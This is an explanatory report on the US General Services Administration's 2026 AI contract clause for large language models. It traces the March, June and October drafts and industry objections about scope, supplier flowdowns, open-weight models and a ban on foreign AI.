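# Technology companies' objections to the US General Services Administration's AI contract clause

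## How GSA buys AI and how the clause was drafted

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the US federal government, drafted GSAR 552.239-7001, a standard clause for government contracts in which a large language model (LLM) handles government data. An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of data to answer prompts in natural language. The clause covers who owns the data, what AI companies may do with it, how far foreign entities may control the models, and what vendors must report to the government. The data-analysis software company Palantir, the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and many trade associations objected to the drafts. GSA rewrote parts of the text and put it into force on October 19, 2026, before going through the formal procedure for making a regulation.

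### GSA's contracts and why one clause travels far

A federal agency that wants software can run its own competition and sign its own contract, or it can order from a contract that GSA has already negotiated, which is usually quicker. The best known of these arrangements is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), also called the Federal Supply Schedule. It works like a catalogue, and offers printer paper, auditing services and aircraft parts as well as software. A company signs a contract with GSA that fixes its prices and general terms, and an agency then places an order under that contract, say for a thousand chatbot licences. The general terms apply to the order without being renegotiated.

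GSA's other contracts of this kind include Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts, which cover information technology, and OASIS+, a family of contracts for professional services. In their analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) expected the clause to apply to all of these.

Millions of federal employees have used OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude under OneGov, GSA's programme of governmentwide deals, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. In late October 2026, a week after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies get 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase.

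A single clause can reach all Schedule sellers because of how GSA updates the Schedule. GSA periodically revises the MAS solicitation, the standing invitation to sell through the catalogue, in a numbered "refresh". It then sends existing sellers a "mass modification", which makes the same change in every contract. Without this, sellers' terms would differ depending on when they joined, as the law blog Inside Government Contracts (2025) explained. Sellers have to accept the modification, and for Refresh 30, in late 2025, they had 90 days to do so, according to JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover*. But they don't negotiate the wording individually. In March 2026, GSA intended to use this process to put the AI clause into all existing and new MAS contracts, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

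GSA's terms apply only to purchases made through its own contracts. FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA's proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026) reports that Menaka Kalaskar, who heads Palantir's US government legal and contracting team, warned at a public session in July that agencies might go to non-GSA contracts for the most advanced models if the major developers refused GSA's terms. Although the warning was partly a bargaining position, it identifies GSA's main constraint. The agency can write strict terms, but it cannot make other agencies or vendors use its catalogue.

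### Five procurement terms

The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), a small-business office within the government, describes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) as the main regulation that all federal agencies follow when they buy goods and services from the private sector. The FAR governs, for example, how officials must research the market before they buy.

The GSAR is GSA's own supplement to the FAR and is meant to control the relationship between GSA and its contractors (GSA, 2021). Part 539 of the GSAR sets out when a contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, must insert the AI clause, and Part 552 contains its wording.

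The prime contractor is the company that signs with the government. If a consulting firm sells an agency a chatbot that runs on a second company's model in a third company's data centre, the consulting firm is the prime contractor and is responsible to the government for the other two companies.

A flowdown is the prime contractor's duty to write a clause's requirements into its contracts with suppliers, so a GSA clause can bind firms that have never dealt with GSA. For example, if the consulting firm must delete all government data when the contract ends, it needs the model company and the data-centre company to promise the same. In the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the prime contractor was responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even one that was not its subcontractor.

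A class deviation is an agency's decision to depart from its published regulation for a whole class of contracts, before or without formal rulemaking. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Updates Market Research Rules With Class Deviation for FAR Part 10* reported that GSA used one to change its market research rules, effective immediately. Such deviations have become routine under the Trump administration's overhaul of the FAR. JD Supra's *The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement Winter Training Conference Recap* reported that the council in charge of the FAR finished redrafting it at the end of September 2025, and that agencies put the new text into effect through deviations. The first four proposed rules to make the changes permanent did not come until June 23, 2026. GSA also chose to use a deviation for the AI clause before starting rulemaking.

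### What prompted the clause

The clause draws on three White House documents from 2025. Two are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The third is Executive Order 14319, which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles".

M-25-22 shaped the clause most. It directed agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, including protections against "vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without losing its data or rebuilding its systems. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), traced the March draft's rules on open data formats and data export to that instruction. M-25-21 had less influence. It requires agencies to complete impact assessments for some uses of AI, and the March draft required vendors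 to supply the information agencies would need for them. GSA took the definition of an LLM and the two principles from the executive order.

Parts of the draft go beyond the White House documents. OMB's M-25-22 states a policy of buying American and making the most of AI developed in the United States. In the March draft, GSA turned this preference into a ban on foreign AI systems and components, with no exceptions. OMB had not asked for the ban in those terms, so vendors could argue that GSA had overreached.

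GSA explains the clause as a way to protect data. Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, GSA's purchasing arm, told the July session that bringing AI into government carries a responsibility that GSA was trying to define. "We must protect the people's data," she said, adding that agencies must also be able to adopt AI quickly and with confidence. Few of the companies that objected disputed either aim. They complained that particular provisions would hinder adoption to protect data, or would burden vendors without protecting any data.

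### The March draft

GSA released the first text of the clause on March 6, 2026, in an advance notice of MAS Refresh 31, and gave companies two weeks to comment. The law firm Sheppard Mullin pointed out in *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that GSA used the comment process for Schedule refreshes instead of notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure agencies normally use to make regulations. The refresh notice also covered sales reporting, toner cartridges and replica weapons.

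Companies asked for more time. On March 19, a day before comments were due, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and removed the clause from Refresh 31. In the amended notice, GSA (2026) said it would consider all relevant comments but would not formally respond to them. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that the clause was then a candidate for Refresh 32. Hagan (2026) reported in *Here's What Contractors Need to Know About GSA Multiple Award Schedule* that the clause was not in that refresh when GSA previewed it in May.

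Accounts differ on when the first draft appeared. FedScoop's report on the July session and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) date it to January. Most other law firms date it to March, including Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The two dates can be reconciled if, as Letson and colleagues report, GSA circulated a draft in January on Interact, its online platform for vendors, and an informal draft followed in March.

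Some of the January dates probably refer to the March text, because Alston & Bird says companies attacked the "January" draft for its excessive scope, which was also the complaint about the March text. GSA labeled the March text "FEB 2026", which matches neither month. March 6 is the date that matters for the dispute, since the June draft revised the March text and the law firms' comparisons start from that text.

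GSA marked the clause "GSAR Deviation" in the March draft, so it had a deviation in mind from the beginning, before the summer's objections.

### The June draft and the July session

The second version appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on June 17 (91 FR 36559). GSA narrowed the clause from AI systems in general to LLMs and gave it a new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs)". It set August 3 as the deadline for comments and asked five questions in particular:

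1. Does the new description of when the clause applies answer earlier concerns about its breadth?
2. Are the requirements on data ownership, data protection and contractor accountability clear?
3. Are the roles of the contractor and of the LLM's developer, operator, integrator and service provider clear, and do the flowdown paragraphs match them?
4. Do companies understand how to carry out the flowdowns?
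5. Does the clause deal adequately with foreign ownership or control of LLMs?

The last question concerned the danger, described by Alston & Bird, that someone abroad might covertly change a model in a way that affects government data or decisions while the contractor stays the same. An ordinary check on who owns the contractor would not detect this.

On July 14 GSA held a three-hour listening session at the George Washington University Law School. Trade associations, companies, academics and individual practitioners spoke, and officials asked them to propose specific changes and provide evidence of costs. The officials conceded that the draft was not final and said the main difficulty was deciding who is responsible for each obligation when several companies build, host, adapt and sell one system. Three of the five questions relate to that problem.

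### The comments

By the August deadline, 79 companies, associations and other stakeholders had submitted comments, up from five on the GSA docket in early July. The trade outlet Nextgov/FCW took the later count from the government's comment site, and it appeared in Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule*. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause altogether. Nextgov/FCW found that this set it apart from the rest of the industry, but its reporters had read only about a dozen of the 79 submissions, so others may have asked for the same. More commonly, commenters wanted GSA to revise the text. They included the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, and the Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors. The council welcomed several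 of the June changes but still asked for clearer scope and a phased start, according to its summary of its letter (PSC, 2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Software Alliance and the Software & Information Industry Association also asked for clearer scope. Nvidia and Microsoft were most concerned about third-party and open models, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A few participants in the July session wanted a stronger clause. They asked for access to a model's full reasoning instead of summaries, and for incident reports to cover things a model does on its own. Four civil-society groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticised the "Unbiased AI Principles" in a joint letter, but the Center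 for Democracy & Technology later praised the final text as a stronger foundation for protecting government data, according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*.

### The October clause

GSA issued the final text on September 28 by adding it to an existing memo, RGO-2026-01. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, had first issued the memo in January to approve a batch of deviations from the GSAR (Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Executive Order 14275, the order behind the FAR overhaul, aims to simplify purchasing rules and remove those that no statute requires. Adding a long new clause seems at odds with that aim, but in an April version of the memo, GSA (2026) had reserved the option to add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires. The three White House documents therefore matter to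 the clause's standing as well as its content.

Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that officers could choose whether to add it to existing contracts. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was using the feedback to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more commercially workable. GSA had declined to respond formally to the spring comments and did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so the best evidence of which objections persuaded it is how the wording changed between drafts.

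GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through MAS Refresh 34 on November 6, after a vendor webinar on October 26, according to Wiley's October 13 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Whether the refresh went ahead that day is unconfirmed. The clause had already missed two refreshes, so the planned date alone is weak evidence that it did.

Formal rulemaking appears not to have started. GSA had set no dates for it at the beginning of October, and on November 27 *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what private buyers could borrow from the clause, still described it as a future step. In the June notice, GSA said only that it wanted feedback before further action, which might be a deviation, formal rulemaking or both. The notice causes some confusion because the Federal Register filed it under "Proposed Rule" and several law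 firms used the same phrase. Under the September memo, a rulemaking would bring another round of public comment, and the October text remains GSA's policy until the agency completes a rulemaking or rescinds the deviation.

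## Which contracts and companies the clause binds

A contracting officer has to decide whether a purchase needs the AI clause. A company that signs a contract containing the clause has to work out which of its suppliers must also follow it. GSA rewrote the rules on both points in each version.

For example, a software firm might sell a benefits agency a case-management platform on which caseworkers open files, record decisions and set deadlines. The platform also has a button for summarising long files. When a caseworker presses it, the platform sends the file to a closed model that another company owns and runs, then displays the summary. The software firm cannot see inside the model and pays for access under the model company's standard terms of service.

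### What triggers the clause

In the March draft, GSA told contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Crowell & Moring noted that the draft did not define the phrase, and other paragraphs suggested a broad reading. A contractor had to disclose every AI system it used to perform the contract. It was also responsible for another company's AI, whether it supplied that AI to the agency or only used it to do the work. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra (2026), the clause covered both situations. Under that interpretation, an accounting firm whose staff drafted an audit report with a chatbot would have to comply with the whole clause, including the ban on foreign AI, even though the agency had only bought an audit.

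The March draft contained one exception, but only by cross-reference. GSA took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute that excludes any common commercial product with embedded AI, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". In June, GSA wrote this exception into the clause itself. BSA, the enterprise software industry's trade association, traced the exception to the statute in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) and objected that Congress had passed the statute before generative AI was widely available.

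The June draft required contracting officers to insert the clause "when Government data will be processed by a LLM", even in contracts for commercial products. It exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products and LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured".

The case-management platform shows how hard these exceptions were to apply, since two contracting officers could reasonably disagree about whether they covered it. The agency's files clearly go through an LLM. The software firm could say that its platform is a common commercial product, but the model runs on another company's servers and is arguably not "embedded" in the platform. The firm could also say that the agency wanted case management and that the summaries are incidental, but that argument gets weaker if caseworkers rely on a summary for every file.

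### The Coalition's objections to the June wording

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement went through the June trigger phrase by phrase, starting with "processed by". LLM products often pass data through several components before it reaches the model. One component may extract text from a scanned form, for example, and another may clean up that text. The Coalition wanted GSA to count only data that goes directly into the model.

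The Coalition also expected cautious contracting officers to insert the clause just in case, especially in contracts like the Schedule, which set terms before orders are placed. It therefore asked that officers document a finding that an LLM would process government data before inserting the clause.

The phrase "common commercial product" was unclear because the FAR already defines a "commercial product", and GSA had added "common" without explaining what it changed. Word processors and map apps are consumer goods, but the Coalition asked whether a large business software package with an AI assistant would qualify, and when a new tool becomes common. It also pointed out that many products call a model through a connection, as the case-management platform does, and that these pose the same risks as products with a model built in. Its proposed exception covered any LLM "used with, integrated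 into, or embedded in" a commercial product as the FAR defines it.

That exception would have limited the clause mainly to systems built specially for the government. Under the FAR, a commercial product is roughly anything of a type that private customers ordinarily use and that its maker has sold or offered to the public. Most off-the-shelf AI applications fit that description, and the Schedule is meant for commercial goods and services. BSA asked for a similar exception, which would have had the same effect, and wanted GSA to name software applications, analytics services and cloud services as examples of exempt products.

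The objection to "incidental" was stronger. GSA had given officers no test for it, and the Coalition predicted that they would include the clause when in doubt. Contractors whose employees use AI to draft, research or write code would then face licence terms and data-handling rules on contracts that have nothing to do with AI. The Coalition proposed that the clause not cover AI that a contractor uses to produce a professional service, unless the agency has ordered an AI product or specified an AI tool. It also asked GSA to say whether the clause applied to a whole contract, to a single order or to separate items within one.

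BSA argued that the nature of a product is a better guide to whether the clause should apply than the agency's purpose in buying it, because an agency may have several purposes and they may change. Its example was a work-management platform with AI features for ranking tasks. The customer can switch off these features without affecting the rest of the contract.

### The October trigger

The October clause applies to purchases of LLMs, chatbots, agentic systems, LLM-enabled document or productivity tools, and similar systems, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It covers these products only if the LLM is a material feature and Government Data goes into the model or comes out of it.

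Wiley describes the clause as "self-deleting", meaning that it can stay in the contract but has no effect in certain circumstances, such as when the contractor uses LLMs only in its own internal systems. It also has no effect when the product has LLM functions but the agency does not require them, use them or put Government Data through them. However, Will reported that the contracting officer can still identify internal tools to which the clause will apply.

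The exemption for internal use gave the Coalition most of what it wanted on the term "incidental". The accounting firm in the March example can now draft its audit with a chatbot without taking on the clause's duties, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. The exemption makes sense if the main concern is burden, but it fits less well with GSA's stated aim of protecting data. An accountant who pastes agency records into the firm's chatbot may send them to the same model company that would receive them from the case-management platform. Confidentiality terms elsewhere in the contract may cover this. If they don't, the agency depends on the contracting officer to notice the problem and apply the clause to the tool.

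GSA also moved towards the Coalition's position on "processed by", since data "submitted to or produced by" an LLM is a narrower category than data that passes through any part of an AI product. GSA does not appear to have adopted the documented finding. The self-deleting wording addresses the same problem differently, because even if officers insert the clause too often, its duties do not fall on every contractor. But the contractor must then judge whether the clause has any effect, and may discover a mistake only in a dispute.

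GSA decided against the industry on commercial products. In June, a word processor was the standard example of a product the clause did not cover. In October, GSA expressly listed LLM-enabled document tools among the covered products. An office suite with a built-in writing assistant, which had a good claim to the June exception, now has a poor one. The Coalition's complaint about the term "embedded" no longer matters, because the new test does not depend on where the model is located.

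GSA moved closer to BSA's position by considering the product's features instead of the purpose of the purchase. BSA's work-management platform would probably fall outside the clause if the agency left the AI features off. But "material feature" may be as hard to apply as "incidental", and it is not on Wiley's list of newly defined terms. For the case-management platform, the agency can avoid the issue by disabling the summary button. If caseworkers use the button every day on real files, the software firm will struggle to argue that the feature is immaterial.

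### March: the contractor answers for everyone

When the clause applies to a contract, the company that makes the AI model has usually signed nothing with the government. In the March draft, GSA called such a company a "Service Provider", a term that also covered companies providing the AI only indirectly. GSA held the contractor responsible for the Service Provider's compliance with the whole clause.

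Many of the clause's paragraphs imposed duties on "the Contractor and Service Provider". For instance, both had to keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. But a contract does not normally bind a company that has not signed it, so the government could enforce these duties only against the contractor, which had to find its own way of passing them on to the service provider.

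In the example, the software firm is the contractor and the model company is the Service Provider. If the model company runs its model on rented servers, the servers' owner is probably a Service Provider too, since it provides the AI system indirectly. GSA did not prescribe a document for the model company or the server owner to sign, but the software firm would be in breach if the model company kept copies of case files after the contract ended. The software firm also had to give the agency 30 days' notice before bringing in another model company, and ensure that the new company followed the clause.

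For a particular order, the parties could adjust the clause's paragraphs on data rights, privacy, data export and changes to the AI, but GSA left the paragraph on Service Providers off the list of terms they could change.

### June: four roles

In June, GSA divided the supply chain into four roles, based on the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Each role came with a companion clause setting out its duties. The definitions below follow Crowell & Moring, and the last column applies them to the example.

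| Role | Companion clause | What the company does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | 552.239-7001-1 | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | The model company |
| LLM System Operator | 552.239-7001-2 | Hosts and runs the model | The model company, or a cloud company that runs the model for it |
| LLM System Integrator | 552.239-7001-3 | Selects and adapts the model for a particular use, for instance by writing its standing instructions | The software firm |
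| LLM Service Provider | 552.239-7001-4 | Delivers the finished application to government users | The software firm |

"Service Provider" meant any outside company behind the AI in the March draft, but the company closest to the government user in the June draft.

A company with several roles needed several companion clauses. The software firm signs the main contract, so the main clause binds it directly, and it must get the model company to accept clauses -1 and -2. If the software firm sells through a reseller, as many do in the federal market, the reseller is the prime contractor. The reseller must pass clauses -3 and -4 to the software firm, and clauses -1 and -2 must reach a model company with which the reseller may have no dealings. Letson and colleagues stressed that the duties had to reach companies throughout the supply chain, including those that might not be party to the prime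 contract.

GSA also softened the March rule, which had made the contractor responsible for everything its suppliers did. The June draft required the contractor to "exercise due diligence" in selecting and overseeing suppliers. It could demonstrate this by including the clause in its contracts with them or by obtaining an attestation, a statement from someone with "appropriate authority" at the supplier that the supplier had implemented the requirements.

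Under one paragraph, the contractor "must" flow down the companion clauses, but under another, flowdown was one of two ways to show diligence. A firm with an attestation but no signed companion clause therefore could not be sure that it had complied. The contractor also had to tell the agency which company filled each role, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract set another date.

BSA called the division into roles a "meaningful improvement" over applying the same duties to every subcontractor, but it found several gaps:

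- GSA had not said who had the authority to sign an attestation, what form it should take or how often a contractor had to show compliance. BSA asked for a standard template. It also wanted GSA to accept documents that suppliers already have, such as independent security audits and the authorisation files from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.
- The exceptions in the trigger did not extend to the flowdown. If the case-management platform included a map tool with an LLM in it, the map company might be exempt when selling directly to the agency and still have to sign a companion clause when selling through the software firm.
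- Only companies in the four roles could receive government data. On a plain reading, this shut out an ordinary help desk or hosting company that had no AI role but needed access to keep the platform working.

GSA could fix each of these problems with better drafting, but a model company's refusal to sign is harder to fix. According to the Coalition, the major model companies sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not issue attestations for individual customers' contracts. The software firm in the example therefore cannot get the model company to sign. It can look for another model, sell the platform without the summary button, or sign the government contract and hope that the model company happens to comply.

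### Responsibility without control

BSA described the problem as one of "flow ups". In a conventional flowdown, a prime contractor uses its power as a customer to pass the government's terms to its subcontractors. For example, a builder can make those terms a condition of hiring an electrician for a government job. A software firm usually has a general agreement with a model company that covers both its private and public business, instead of hiring it for one contract. The firm may also be a small customer of a much larger company, with little power to impose the government's terms.

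The Coalition said most contractors use or adapt other companies' models. These contractors can document their own settings and test samples of the output, but they generally can't guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the model company's staff from reviewing content, or make the company disclose the steps between a prompt and an answer. The Coalition also worried about general office tools, such as companywide AI subscriptions. If a contractor's staff used one on a government contract, its vendor might count as a developer or service provider, even though the contractor had not bought the tool for that contract.

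Palantir objected to taking responsibility for third-party models. It sells agencies a platform on which they can use models from several developers, so it is in much the same position as the software firm in the example, on a far larger scale. BSA made the general argument for platform companies, saying that GSA had failed to distinguish between a model, software that uses the model and a platform that gives customers access to models. Apart from data export, most of the duties concerned things that only the developer controls. BSA added that customers increasingly choose the model themselves or share the choice with the vendor. A platform company's case is strongest when the agency chooses the model, because it is odd to hold the company responsible for vetting the agency's choice.

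Microsoft filed a comment (GSA-GSAR-2026-0331-0068), and Will named it among the large companies with major concerns about the June draft. Microsoft would have held different combinations of the four roles from one sale to the next, because it trains models, hosts other companies' models on its Azure cloud and sells finished assistants such as Copilot. It would have had to ask a model company to accept the government's terms in some sales, and would have been asked to accept them itself in others.

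Senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd had made a similar complaint on June 11, before GSA published the second draft. In a passage that BSA quoted, they said the clause made prime contractors liable for AI subcontractors that might have no direct relationship with a federal agency. They also cited a statute that will limit such flowdowns in Pentagon purchases.

These objections show that many contractors lack control, but not that every company does. Someone who publishes a model for free download may never deal with the contractor, which is why the PSC singled out open-weight developers when it called the flowdown unworkable. A company that sells access to a closed model has a contract with its customer and could change the terms, but has chosen not to. BSA's members include model developers, such as OpenAI and Cohere, and many companies that build on such models. The inability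 that BSA attributed to some of its members is partly the result of commercial decisions by others.

### Who answers to the government

GSA's argument rests on the agency having a contract with only one company in the chain, the software firm. If the model company mishandles a case file, the agency has no contract under which to pursue it. The software firm chose the model, built it into the product and charges for the result. If the software firm is not responsible either, the agency bears the loss although it had the least say in these decisions. Prime contractors in other fields are responsible for their suppliers for the same reason.

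Several of the industry's proposals would have left this gap open. BSA wanted the clause to apply only to LLM developers, and to other companies only where they design, build, deploy and operate custom LLM systems for the government. In the example, the software firm would have no duties under the clause, and the model company, which the clause was aimed at, would have no government contract to put it in. BSA also proposed replacing the mandatory flowdown with disclosure of the models in use, so that agencies could choose for themselves. Disclosure would not give an agency a remedy if something went wrong.

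The Coalition proposed a safe harbour instead. A contractor would not be liable if it failed to comply because a model company refused to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or cooperate. This is fair to the contractor, but it weakens the incentive to reach an agreement. A model company could refuse the terms without its customers losing any government business, so those customers would have little reason to press it to accept them.

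The Coalition also suggested that GSA address the imbalance of power by negotiating terms with the leading model companies itself and publishing a list of those it had accepted. Contractors would choose from the list instead of obtaining their own signatures. GSA is better placed to do this than most contractors because it already negotiates governmentwide deals with AI companies through OneGov.

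### October: duties follow the data

GSA kept the prime contractor responsible for implementing the clause but changed which suppliers the contractor must bring into compliance. It removed the definitions of the four roles and defined a "Subcontractor" as any firm, at any level of the supply chain, that provides goods or services for the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, had argued for this principle over the summer in a comment that Will quoted: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

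According to Wiley, the contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes Government Data as part of the product. Handling data does not by itself require a flowdown. GSA also addressed BSA's complaint about help desks and hosting companies by allowing providers of hosting, support, security and maintenance to access government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

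In the example, the model company still has to accept the clause, because it runs the model and receives the case files. The October text does not fix the break in the chain for a closed model that the software firm reaches over the internet. It does offer a way around the break if a cloud company runs the same model on its own servers and sends no Government Data back to the model company. The cloud company is then the subcontractor, and the model company appears to fall outside the definition. The software firm needs a signature only from the cloud company, which may be more used to government terms.

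The contractor must now use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on its subcontractors. This requires an effort and not a result, which could be read as a concession, but it may be stricter than the "commercially reasonable efforts" the Coalition had asked for. Many US contract lawyers regard "best efforts" as the more demanding standard. Courts do not always distinguish between the two, but GSA used "reasonable efforts" elsewhere in the clause, for the accuracy of a model's answers, which suggests that it meant something different here.

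Wiley lists flowdowns, subcontractor attestations and documented due diligence as the means of demonstrating compliance. The addition of documented diligence should help a software firm that asked for the right terms and recorded the refusal, but it is unclear whether that record would be enough, since the flowdown is still mandatory. The contractor also has less to report. It must notify the agency within 72 hours of a "material violation" of the clause, whereas the June draft covered any known failure to comply.

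The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw "many improvements" in the October text but said several parts of it could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment.

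## Open-source, open-weight and foreign-controlled models

The software firm in the case-management example could not get its model company to accept the government's terms, but it could run a model itself instead. Many developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, usually without contacting the developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are all available this way.

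A software firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can suit an agency that worries about its data. When a caseworker uses the software to summarize a case file, the file goes only to the firm's servers, so the model's publisher never sees it. Under the June draft, however, the firm would have found a downloaded model at least as hard to sell to an agency as a closed one.

### Why publishers could not comply with the June draft

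GSA did not ban open models in June, but the four roles created a problem for software firms that ran these models themselves. The model's publisher was the "LLM Developer", even though it had no part in the sale, and the software firm filled the other three roles. The firm still needed a flowdown or an attestation to show diligence over the publisher.

A flowdown has to be written into a contract, but the only agreement between the publisher and the software firm is the licence that comes with the download. This is a standard text, which the firm can't negotiate, that sets out what users may do with the model and usually disclaims responsibility for the results. An attestation doesn't need a contract, but someone at the publisher has to sign it and accept the legal risk for a sale that earns the publisher nothing. Some models have no obvious signatory, because people often publish adapted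 versions of well-known models, and the author may be a graduate student or an anonymous account.

A large publisher with government business, such as Microsoft or Nvidia, could have posted one attestation for every federal contractor to rely on. Parts would have been easy to sign, since a publisher that receives no government data can safely promise not to train on it. But without a standard template, the software firm could not have known whether a general statement was good enough. The firm would also have had to name the publisher to the agency as the developer and explain why it had no signature.

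Flowdown for open-source models was one of the six main topics of the July listening session, according to Alston & Bird. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, raised the same problem as PSC and proposed that GSA leave open-source and open-weight developers out of the roles if they "do not host services". That condition matters because some companies both publish and host models. The French company Mistral, for instance, publishes the weights of some models and also sells access to models on its own servers. A contractor that uses those servers sends government data to Mistral and has a contract with Mistral that could include the clause.

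### Nvidia's comment

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. It makes most of the chips that run AI models, including downloaded ones, and publishes its own open models, called Nemotron. FedScoop reported that at the July session, Nvidia's AI strategist Shane Shaneman asked GSA to move data-handling duties from the developer to the integrator or operator so that open models could be included. Shaneman expected agencies to use many models at once, with open ones keeping costs manageable.

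Nvidia objected to the draft in a written submission by Bruce Andrews (docket number GSA-GSAR-2026-0331-0049). According to Will, Nvidia argued that publishers of open models could not meet the flowdown requirements and that the draft would therefore exclude them from government contracting. The duties would fall on a publisher that might never receive government data, which Andrews called "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends". Andrews proposed instead that obligations follow the data.

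A comparison with closed models supports this argument. The June draft allowed the software firm to send case files to a closed-model company's servers if that company signed the draft's companion clauses, but the firm could not comply if it kept the files on its own servers and ran an open model. The clause was meant to protect agencies' data but could have left them with less control over it.

But Andrews's rule covers only part of what GSA wanted from developers. A publisher that never sees a case file has still decided what the model learned. If the model tends to leave certain facts out of its summaries, the cause may be a training decision that only the publisher knows about, and the software firm can at best notice the omissions. Duties that depend on knowing how the model was trained therefore can't be assigned to whoever handles the data. Shaneman's version avoids this problem because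 it would have moved only the data-handling duties.

Palantir had the opposite complaint, that platform companies would be responsible for models they do not control. Each objection is reasonable from the company's own position, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody in the supply chain would have been responsible to the government for faults in an open model.

### The July letter on open weights

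Andrews also pointed GSA to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 letter that Nvidia and more than 230 other companies signed. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and IBM. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had not signed by July 27.

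In the letter, which did not discuss GSA's clause, the companies argued that open weights let an organisation use a small, cheap model for routine work and keep the most expensive models for problems that need them. They also expected open weights to increase competition and help outside researchers find and fix flaws.

Their argument about dependence on a single supplier is the most relevant to the clause, because the OMB memorandum behind it tells agencies to avoid vendor lock-in. If an agency's contractor runs a downloaded model, the agency can hire another contractor to run the same file, whereas a closed model is available only from its owner and the owner's partners. GSA would have worked against one of the clause's purposes by excluding open models.

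The letter is weak evidence about the flowdown. A company can favour open weights without having read a procurement clause, and many of the signatories build products on cheap open models. The signatories also conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They concluded that governments should not prohibit open weights, partly because defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. A purchasing agency could agree and still want to know where its own model came from.

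According to a *New York Times* report that Will cited, White House officials said in early August that the federal government would review only closed models for security risks, though this might change as the technology advances. An agency therefore could not rely on another part of government to have checked an open model, and the contract's terms may be the only federal control on which open model a contractor downloads.

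### The March ban on foreign AI

In the March draft, GSA initially required contractors and their service providers to use only "American AI Systems", which it defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

GSA did not define "component", so the ban on components reached much further than the definition of an American system. JD Supra warned contractors that the ban extended to open-source model components of foreign origin. Read literally, the word "manufactured" could cover hardware such as Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. An American company's model might also fail the test. Google develops Gemini through Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

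In its spring comment, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called the ban on components "overly broad" (CGP, 2026). It pointed out that US-based companies often use cloud infrastructure around the world, international training data, overseas developers, and open-source software maintained by international communities. Pullin and colleagues noted that the ban was among the parts of the draft that drew immediate criticism from the industry.

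Agencies could not waive the ban, because GSA had left it off the list of terms that an agency and its contractor could change for a particular order. For example, an agency that needed a foreign speech-recognition model for a rare language could not have agreed to an exception.

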